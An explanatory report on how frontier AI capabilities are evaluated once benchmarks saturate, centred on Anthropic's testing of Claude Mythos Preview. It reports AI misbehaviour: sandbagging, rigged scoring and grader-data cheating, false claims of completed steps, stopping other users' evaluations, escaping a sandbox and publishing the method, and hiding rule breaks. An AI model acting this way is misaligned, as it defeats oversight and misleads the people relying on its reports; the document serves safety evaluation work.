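Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a search for sandbagging in tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Another model graded 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. These were all 403 records from the non-biological tests of the final model and 597 randomly chosen records from biological tests of a helpful-only version. Researchers read the 20 records with suspicious grades and judged that one showed possible sandbagging. In that case the model submitted a lower-scoring answer than it could have,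 apparently to avoid suspicion of cheating. Anthropic doesn't consider this a central example of sandbagging, because the model was not trying to look less capable, but it found the behaviour concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier models.

None of the 597 biological records received a suspicious grade. If the grading model noticed every case of sandbagging, the true rate in those tests would be below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. But the auditing game gives reason to doubt that it noticed every case, because the testers read Cedar's records closely and found nothing wrong with them. The check is good evidence against sandbagging that is clumsy or that the model reasons about openly, but it would probably miss sandbagging that leaves no trace in the records.

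Anthropic also did not fine-tune Mythos Preview for the specific tasks when it tested whether the model could act covertly. Fine-tuning is the form of elicitation that has worked best on stand-ins. Anthropic believes the scores are close to the most that prompting can achieve, but lists sandbagging as a remaining risk.

The other suspicious records show that many ordinary causes can affect a score. In four, the model found a way to cheat, decided not to for ethical reasons, and submitted an answer that scored worse, sometimes zero. These lower scores were a better measure of what the model could do honestly than a cheating model's scores would be. In two others, it rigged the scoring to give itself perfect marks. How testers count such runs can decide the result, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

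Evaluation awareness affects a score only if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic measured this awareness in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. In April 2026 it reported signs of awareness in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In most of the clear cases the model did not mention being tested, so testers who read only its text would have missed them. In ordinary use inside the company, the tool detected signs in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. The simulated conversations were more dramatic than everyday programming, which may explain part of the difference. A second detection method agreed only weakly with the first, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

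To find out whether awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with that awareness in an early version. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model helped users with more harmful requests. Recognising a test had probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was. The experiment measured propensity, so it doesn't establish how awareness affects capability scores. Awareness could lower them if a model holds back on a test of dangerous skills, or raise them if it complies with a request that it would refuse from a real user. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to one form of awareness in particular, the belief that the exercise is a test of capability. It advises testers to report each form separately, because a single overall rate combines forms that affect behaviour differently.

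### Safety margins

If elicitation can't establish an exact upper limit, a developer can leave a safety margin by acting before the measured capability reaches the dangerous level. Redwood Research accepts that elicitation may miss some of a model's ability, as long as the margin is large enough to cover what it misses.

The size of the margin should depend on how much better elicitation is likely to become before the next test, and on how uncertain the present measurement is. For a capability measured as a time horizon, a simple rule would be

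$$\text{level for action} = \frac{\text{dangerous level}}{\text{expected gain} \times \text{measurement error}}.$$

Suppose that a developer considers a 64-hour horizon dangerous and expects better scaffolds to double the horizon before the next test. It could allow for measurement error by using the ratio of the top of the confidence interval to the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, that was 66 hours to 12, or 5.5. The developer should then act when the estimated horizon reaches $64/(2 \times 5.5)$, or about 6 hours. If testing on more long tasks reduced the ratio to 2, it could wait until 16 hours. These numbers are only illustrative, but imprecise tests have a commercial cost because the developer must add safeguards to models that may be harmless.

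The expected gain is harder to estimate. A developer could retest its older models with the latest scaffolds to see how much their scores have risen since release. Past gains have ranged from roughly fivefold in human working time for Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's kernel task to no clear gain for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. If the developer in the example expected a fivefold gain instead of a doubling, it would have to act at about 2.3 hours.

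A margin can also shrink as scaffolds improve. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat its tests and add safeguards when this happens. Once it has published the weights, it can still repeat the tests but can no longer withdraw the model, so the original margin has to cover every later improvement.

No margin of this kind covers sandbagging well, because nobody knows how much ability a sandbagging model might be hiding. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an assessor's comments on an example safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for a programming agent. The assessor worries that, if the agent can deliberately underperform, every statement about its capability carries "an unmeasurable error". The assessor reads the safety case as handling this by relying on protections that don't depend on the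 agent's measured ability, such as checks on the code it produces and physical safeguards that work the same way however capable it is.

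## What evaluators use when benchmarks run out

Developers often have to judge a model that scores near the maximum on existing tests before harder tests are ready. Evaluators therefore combine results from many benchmarks, study how models solve the tasks they get right, give models open-ended projects, and run trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help.

### One index from many benchmarks

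The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and can compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose model A has taken an easy test and a medium one, while model B has taken the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show which model is stronger, and each model's two scores show how much the tests it took differ in difficulty. A chain of such overlaps can link a model from 2023 to one from 2026, although no single benchmark suits both.

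Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score it expects model $m$ to get on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is the curve from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. A program estimates all three from the available scores. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

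Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built the original version of the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They compared it with METR's time horizons, which were not used to calculate it. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark. Both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can mark, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

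A single number cannot show that a model is unusually good at one thing. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the researchers' index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that one dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. Three dimensions still predicted the score on a left-out benchmark slightly better than one did, at least with the statistical methods that predicted best.

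Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index includes tests that the general index does not. Separate indices matter for safety because a model could improve sharply at hacking while its general index hardly changed.

The index also becomes imprecise when a model is better than most of the benchmarks. Solving the formula for capability gives

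$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b} \ln \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the model's score. Epoch AI puts the difficulty of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI at 145.4 and its slope at 0.21. A score of 48% on it implies a capability of 145.0, and a score of 50% implies 145.4. Near the ceiling, 96% implies 160.5 and 98% implies 163.9. The same two-point difference in score, which could easily be chance, moves the estimate by 0.4 points in the middle of the range and 3.4 near the top.

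Faulty questions make this worse, because the formula assumes that a perfect model can score 100%. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on almost every benchmark would not be included. Combining benchmarks keeps them useful for longer, but evaluators still need hard ones.

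### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic adapted the index to find out whether its models were improving faster, and in particular whether help from AI had doubled their rate of improvement. Its version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have results on both the internal and external benchmarks, so the values are not comparable with Epoch's.

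The company plots the index of each of its record-setting models against time. It then chooses a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the slopes:

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points gained per year after the breakpoint}}{\text{points gained per year before it}}$$

Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year until the breakpoint and then 15 points in the next six months, a rate of 30 a year. The ratio of the new rate to the old one is 3. If the newest model's index is 5 points too high, the true gain was 10 points in six months, or 20 a year, and the ratio is 2.

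For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models served as the breakpoint. The range includes 2, so the ratio alone could not establish whether progress had doubled, let alone what caused the change.

Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's collection were below Mythos Preview's level. On such benchmarks, as in the ARC-AGI example, small differences in score produce large differences in the index, so the few harder ones had a large influence on the estimate. To measure this uncertainty, the company recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got wide error bars for the new model. It considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. The small number of models is another weakness, because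 with the latest breakpoint, the second line depends on a single new model.

A steeper slope can also have more than one explanation. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human work done with little help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public because the research details are sensitive. Outside reviewers received more information.

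The ratio also lags by one model. Any acceleration in the progress leading up to Mythos Preview came from the models its developers used to build it. Mythos Preview's own effect on research would appear only in its successors' index scores, after the decision about how to use it.

### Judging models by how they solve easy tasks

Two models that solve the same task get the same score, but their transcripts, the records of their reasoning, messages and tool use, may differ. One model may go straight to the fault in a program while another tries six wrong repairs first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by LASR Labs, Britain's AI Security Institute and others, tested whether such differences reveal how the models would do on harder tasks.

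The researchers recreated saturation using past results. They grouped models by half-year of release and used the seven or eight from one period as references for the eight released in the next. A question counted as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. The researchers used item response theory to calculate each new model's true capability from the remaining questions. The prediction methods could use only transcripts of saturated questions that the new model had answered correctly, so they could not infer its capability from its score. The main test covered four subjects and 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026.

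The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts for signs of greater capability. The researchers used the reference models, whose capability they knew, to convert these judgments into predictions. They measured errors by the squared difference between predicted and true capability:

| Subject | Baseline error | Error with pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
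| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Average | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the average squared error by a factor of 5.3 relative to the baseline. The typical error, which is the square root of that average, fell from about 1.2 units to about 0.5, a 2.3-fold improvement. In the simplest form of item response theory, overestimating a model by 0.5 units means predicting a 62% chance of a correct answer on a question where the true chance is 50%. Overestimating it by 1.2 units means predicting about 77%.

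The baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average capability of the reference models, and new models are usually better than old ones. Extending the past trend would presumably have beaten it too. The gain from pairwise judging was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, the subjects in which models use tools over many steps. Asking the judge to score one transcript at a time worked much less well, with an average error of 1.01.

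Companies often hide their models' reasoning, which would also make evaluation harder for outsiders. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts raised the error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62. But even without it, pairwise judging beat the baseline in coding for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The method failed on the first widely released models trained to reason at length before answering. When the researchers applied it to mathematics in early 2025, the squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The method placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. For a question that such a model had a 50% chance of solving, it would have predicted a chance between 5% and 11%. Deleting the reasoning text roughly halved the error, so the unfamiliar text explains only part of the failure.

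This error arose when models solved problems in a new way, which is also when a developer most needs a warning. A large advance alone was not enough to cause it. In the main test, the error did not grow as new models moved further beyond the best reference model. The researchers discovered the error because they had harder questions to check against, which an evaluator whose benchmarks had run out would not have.

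### Open-ended projects in the real world

Other evaluators give a model one large project and study closely what happens. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call these open-world evaluations and describe them by five features:

- The model works in a real setting, with live services or real users.
- The project would take a person days or weeks, and its steps depend on one another.
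- There are only one or a few tasks.
- People may step in to remove obstacles unrelated to the ability in question.
- Evaluators mainly study the record of what the model did instead of calculating a score.

An evaluation need not have all five. Some of the best-known examples took place in closed test environments:

| Project | Reported cost | What the model achieved | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
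| Writing a C compiler | about $20,000 | Compiled the Linux kernel and passed 99% of a demanding test suite | Produced slow programs; beyond about 100,000 lines of code, repairs broke existing features |
| Running a small shop | not disclosed | Made a weekly profit in its second phase | People manipulated it into giving away stock |
| Playing a Pokémon game | not disclosed | Won battles and advanced the story | Spent about 80 hours stuck in one area |
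| Publishing an iPhone app | about $1,000 | Got the app through Apple's review | Invented a phone number; the app's sound switch did nothing |

Kapoor and colleagues ran the iPhone project themselves with Claude Opus 4.6. The model took about 45 minutes to write a simple breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or faulty infrastructure and once because the model had lost track of login details the researchers had given it.

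Most of the money went on checking whether Apple had replied, and development cost only $25. Partway through the wait, the model reorganised its work without being asked and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The researchers found this change and the invented phone number by reading the logs, and a pass mark alone would not have shown either.

A success like this is a useful early warning. It showed that someone could soon submit large numbers of apps automatically, and the researchers alerted Apple four weeks before they published. But evaluators can't tell from one success how often the model would succeed, and one attempt per model is too few to rank models. Interventions also make it harder to tell how much of the work the model did, so evaluators have to record each one. Repeating the project a year later would not allow a fair comparison, because a new model could find accounts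 of the first attempt online.

### How benchmarks overstate ability

Tests can also make models look more useful than they are. Kapoor and colleagues argue that developers can train a model on any task precise enough for a benchmark. A developer can automatically reward the model for passing thousands of similar tasks, and the model may become very good at them without improving as much at ordinary work. Most benchmarks, including METR's software tasks, are also tidier than real jobs.

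A marking program also checks only what its author thought of. Kapoor and colleagues cite Whitfill and colleagues at METR (2026), who found that maintainers would not accept many of the software fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. The C compiler divided opinion for a similar reason. Some people admired it for compressing months of expert work into two weeks, but critics considered it far below professional standards. The first fault a user reported was titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the simplest program that beginners write.

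The same benchmark can overstate how useful a model typically is and understate the best it can do. A model might pass a coding test with work that no employer would accept, yet fail a web test because a check for bots blocked it. Overstating usefulness matters more for forecasts of automation, while understating ability matters more for decisions about misuse, since someone attacking a computer network does not need code that is easy to maintain.

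### Agents on unpublished research

The gap between passing tests and doing useful work matters greatly for AI research, because developers want to know whether models could speed up the development of their successors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the answers could not be on the internet or in the models' training data.

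They preferred this to sending the agents' papers to a conference, where acceptance depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. A company can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles a model's training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own computing, a separate budget for experiments, and access to programs that review papers.

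The human reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Their initial ideas were sensible and resembled the original authors' early approaches, but the agents dropped these ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to build a detector and concluded that none could work, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called a "huge leap".

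The agents had clear signs that something was wrong. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

A weak scaffold could explain some of this. A software fault reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and each time the agent lost some of what it had learned. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the table-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, trying too many ideas and running too few thorough experiments, and it also failed to make a new contribution.

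Like any failed test, the rejections cannot show that no agent could have done better, and there were only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But they published what materials they could and surveyed twelve collaborators in advance. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would get a weak acceptance or better. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

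An outside test of Mythos Preview gives some support. According to Anthropic, the model rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test those four. The testers still noted that Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The model had little time for experiments, but the task was easier than most research because it had a clear measure of success.

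These results are evidence that agents of mid-2026 could not replace researchers, but they are weaker evidence that agents could not speed up research. Kirgis and colleagues concede that progress in AI may depend less on answering open-ended questions than on improving scores on well-defined measures, which agents already do well.

### Trials with people

For biological weapons, the main worry is that a model could help a person do what they could not do alone. An uplift trial measures this directly by comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

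The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to have access to language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

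The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) achieved. Growing cells was the task completed most often. The success rate was 69% with models and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, a larger share of people with models than without reached the step.

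Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, though a small harm is also possible. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

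The trial could easily have missed an important effect. Before it began, the researchers expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Because far fewer did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 315 people in each group, four times as many as took part. The 153 participants had already spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory.

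A trial of computer-based tasks gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The results probably differ partly because the tasks required different skills. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video is better than text for learning to handle cells. Models also often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a novice may not notice. Written tests of biological knowledge can therefore overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory.

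The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, which limits how far the result applies to later models. Participants mainly used models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. If time horizons in software double every four months, they grew almost threefold between the end of the trial and publication. Progress in laboratory advice may have been slower or faster, but we can't assume there was none. Users may also get better at working with the models, since 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

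Expert red-teaming is quicker. Specialists question a model for days or weeks, try to obtain dangerous help and judge how useful it would be. They can use the newest model and follow up on surprising answers. But the result depends on their judgment, and they may overrate the help a novice would get. In explaining why benchmarks and novices gave such different results, Hong and colleagues point out that experts know which questions to ask and can discard wrong answers. When the concern is that a model might help trained scientists, experts are a realistic stand-in for the user.

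### Cost, speed and the direction of errors

| Method | Cost and speed | Objectivity | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | Cheap and quick once benchmark scores exist | Fixed calculation, but the choice of benchmarks affects it | Either way, with wide uncertainty near the ceiling |
| Transcripts of solved tasks | Cheap and quick; another model does the judging | Depends on the judge and the reference models | Too low when models work in a new way |
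| Open-ended projects | Often thousands of dollars and days or weeks per project, plus experts' time | Low, with few tasks and much interpretation | Too low if the set-up is weak; too high if people's help goes unrecorded |
| Trials with people | Thousands of hours of participants' time, and months before results | High, with random groups and blind assessment | Too low for newer models or more skilled users |
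| Expert red-teaming | Experts' time for days or weeks | Low, because it relies on their judgment | Too high for novices; too low if the experts miss something |

Laboratory trials are the most objective of these methods, but also the slowest. A developer can have an index and transcript judgments soon after it runs its benchmarks, but a trial may take longer than the interval between two models, in which case its result describes an earlier model. Still, of these methods, only a laboratory trial has produced an upper estimate of how much models actually help people, which was 2.62-fold for novices using mid-2025 models.

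Several of the methods are most likely to err by underestimating a model's abilities, which is the more dangerous error in a test meant to rule out harm. Agreement between them is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because a new kind of model could both fool the transcript judge and be more capable than an old trial suggests. Disagreement can be more informative. If the index rises sharply while the model still fails at open-ended projects, it may have improved mainly at tasks that a program can grade, or the scaffold may be limiting it. Reading the logs can help show which.

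The quick methods can also show when the result of a slower study is out of date. A developer that wants to rely on an earlier trial could compare its new model with the models the participants used, on biology tasks that none of them has saturated. If the new model scores much higher, a finding that the older models gave little help is weak evidence about the new one.

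## Claude Mythos Preview: tested, used internally and not generally released

In early 2026, Anthropic needed several of these methods at once to judge a model that reached the top of many of its tests. On 7 April it published a system card for the model, Claude Mythos Preview, describing in almost 250 pages what the model can do and how it behaves. It was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it did not make generally available.

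### From training to internal use

Early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities. Anthropic had previously let staff use new models as soon as their training results looked acceptable. This time, it first gave a small group 24 hours to look for signs that the model might damage the company's own systems.

The group ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real programming requests from staff, looked for sandbagging, and had another model stage situations in which Mythos Preview could misbehave. Security specialists tried to get Mythos Preview to steal its own weights, and it refused. The group found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, although the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had made up. Research leaders then lifted the block, and staff began using the model on 24 February, six weeks before the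 system card appeared.

The review missed the worst behaviour. During internal use, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped similar evaluations for every other user. In a test, the model was told to escape from a restricted computer, which was separate from the systems that hold the model's weights. It escaped, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

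Behaviour that rare is hard to catch in a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000 interactions, reviewers need about 300,000 interactions. Giving more people access would have produced enough interactions but defeated the purpose of holding the model back. Anthropic's automated checks could not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened. The company admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first gave the model to staff. It changed the training, saw no equally severe incidents with the final version, and plans to repeat the review for future models.

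### Research tasks that no longer ruled anything out

Anthropic's safety policy covers the danger of a model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic previously ruled this out using a suite of research tasks. The table shows the results for tasks on which scores can keep rising, and the score on each that Anthropic compares to a given amount of skilled human work.

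| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 252-fold | 190-fold | 399-fold | 300-fold: 40 hours |
| Forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3: 40 hours |
| Speeding up language-model training | 16.5-fold | 34-fold | 51.9-fold | over 4-fold: 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | over 12: 4 hours |
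| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90%: 40 hours |

Mythos Preview reached every level equivalent to four or eight hours of work and two of the three equivalent to 40 hours, falling short only on the compiler task. Anthropic concluded that the suite "no longer provides evidence that capabilities are short of the thresholds of interest". Earlier models had already passed most of the levels, so Mythos Preview only made an existing problem more obvious. Anthropic published the scores to compare its models with one another, and left out tasks with capped scores because recent models no longer differed on them.

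The table needs some caution even as a comparison. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5 on three of the five tasks, so a small difference is weak evidence of a difference in general ability. Mythos Preview's lead on all five is more convincing, although Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the first task with the experimental scaffold.

During this testing, Mythos Preview found two ways of cheating that Anthropic had not seen before in these tasks. When asked to speed up language-model training, it moved the computation into a part of the program that ran outside the timer, so the timed part only had to look up the result. In the forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on that data. Anthropic excluded the affected runs, and people checked every run that produced a top score.

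The other fault was a bug in Anthropic's software that limited every model to a context of 200,000 tokens, including models that can take in a million. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and found that its earlier conclusions still held. But it also wrote that oversights discovered late in the evaluation "had put us at risk of underestimating model capabilities", a description that fits the context bug. It said it was not confident that it had found all such problems.

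### Judgement in place of scores

After Mythos Preview saturated the research suite, Anthropic surveyed 18 people who had been working with the model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolds. Respondents complained about how the model handled vague, week-long tasks, checked its work, followed instructions and judged which ideas were worth pursuing.

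These answers are similar to those for Opus 4.6, when five of 16 staff thought the model could do the job within three months or was already doing it. Mythos Preview was far more capable, so either the survey measures capability only roughly or staff had come to expect more of a junior colleague. This time Anthropic did not question the staff who gave optimistic answers, though it suspected that doing so would again have lowered the numbers.

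Staff also estimated how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. Anthropic concluded that research had sped up by less than this, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that the pace of progress had less than doubled, and that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double it.

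That estimate allows a rough calculation. Suppose that multiplying productivity by $u$ multiplies the pace of progress by $u^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity, or how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If it takes a 40-fold gain in productivity to double the pace, then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 40} \approx 0.19, \quad \text{and} \quad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3.$$

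On these assumptions, Mythos Preview would speed up progress by about 30%. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead, the same fourfold gain would double the rate of progress. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on an elasticity that outsiders can't check and on people's impressions of their own productivity. The slope ratio couldn't settle the matter either, because its range included a doubling.

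Anthropic also followed up on several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. In each case the contribution was real but smaller than it first appeared, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Since Anthropic checked only the enthusiastic reports, it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

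To show what the model still did badly, Anthropic described three failures from everyday work:

- In a technical tutorial, the model made four separate factual errors, which the user caught although the model had been asked twice to check its facts. It also reported that a training run had finished when it had only read the target figure.
- Asked how Anthropic's own programming interface behaves, it gave two confident and contradictory explanations. A single test call, which it made only when the user asked for one, showed what was true.
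- After finishing an optimisation task, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as its new best result.

In METR's terms these are real failures, meaning they have no easy fix. Several Anthropic employees had been working on such problems full time for months, and the company doubted that better elicitation would generally remove them. The examples are good evidence that the model needs supervision, but weaker evidence of how much it could speed up research when supervised. Anthropic also picked them partly because they were easy to share.

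The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes the final determinations under Anthropic's safety policy, concluded from conversations with employees and from watching the research itself that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic called this the main reason for deciding that the model had not crossed the threshold, and held the conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. People outside the company have to take much of this judgement on trust because, as Anthropic conceded, it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible" when the model does so well on the kinds of task that can serve as a formal test.

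### Cyber tests close to their ceiling

Cybersecurity benchmarks were also becoming too easy to measure the model's full ability, although its successes were still evidence of what it could do. Anthropic could run 35 of the Cybench exercises, and Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark is no longer informative enough about the best models, and began considering whether to keep reporting results from such exercises.

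CyberGym still showed a difference, with Mythos Preview scoring 83% and Opus 4.6 scoring 67%. Its 1,507 tasks require a model to reproduce a known flaw in real software from a short description. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw, and suggested that the benchmark was probably already saturated in practice. It also used a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which would cut the lead to nine points.

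Anthropic therefore relied more on tests with real software. In one test, it gave models a collection of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and asked them to turn a crash into a working attack. Mythos Preview did so far more often than earlier models. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, both since repaired. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably.

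Removing the two flaws made the test harder, but it also raised the score of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 and so showed more of what that model could do. Judging from a few transcripts, Anthropic thinks Sonnet had recognised the flaws as promising but couldn't exploit them, and did better once it had to look elsewhere.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The most demanding was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so three in ten probably understates what it could do in that simulation.

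The simulation was easier than a real attack in other ways. The model started with access to the network, nobody defended the network, and actions that would normally set off an alarm carried no penalty. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it was inside their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The system card also reports that the model failed to find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox in a hard test run by outside partners.

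The model had also failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, on ordinary computers. A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the 32-step attack in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that six is an improvement on the earlier version's three, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more telling, because anyone who had taken the April failure as evidence of inability would have been wrong within weeks, without the release of a new model.

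According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners received the newer, stronger version of Mythos Preview from the start, while several early evaluations used a weaker one that was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. People disagreed publicly over whether Mythos Preview was special partly because they were comparing different versions under the same name.

The AI Security Institute's shorter exercises had become too easy by then. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though the institute deliberately keeps the token limit low. Without that limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. It is now building simulations with active defences.

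### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and turn many of them into working attacks. Anthropic gave this ability as its main reason for not releasing the model generally. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software, so the company decided to give them a head start. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

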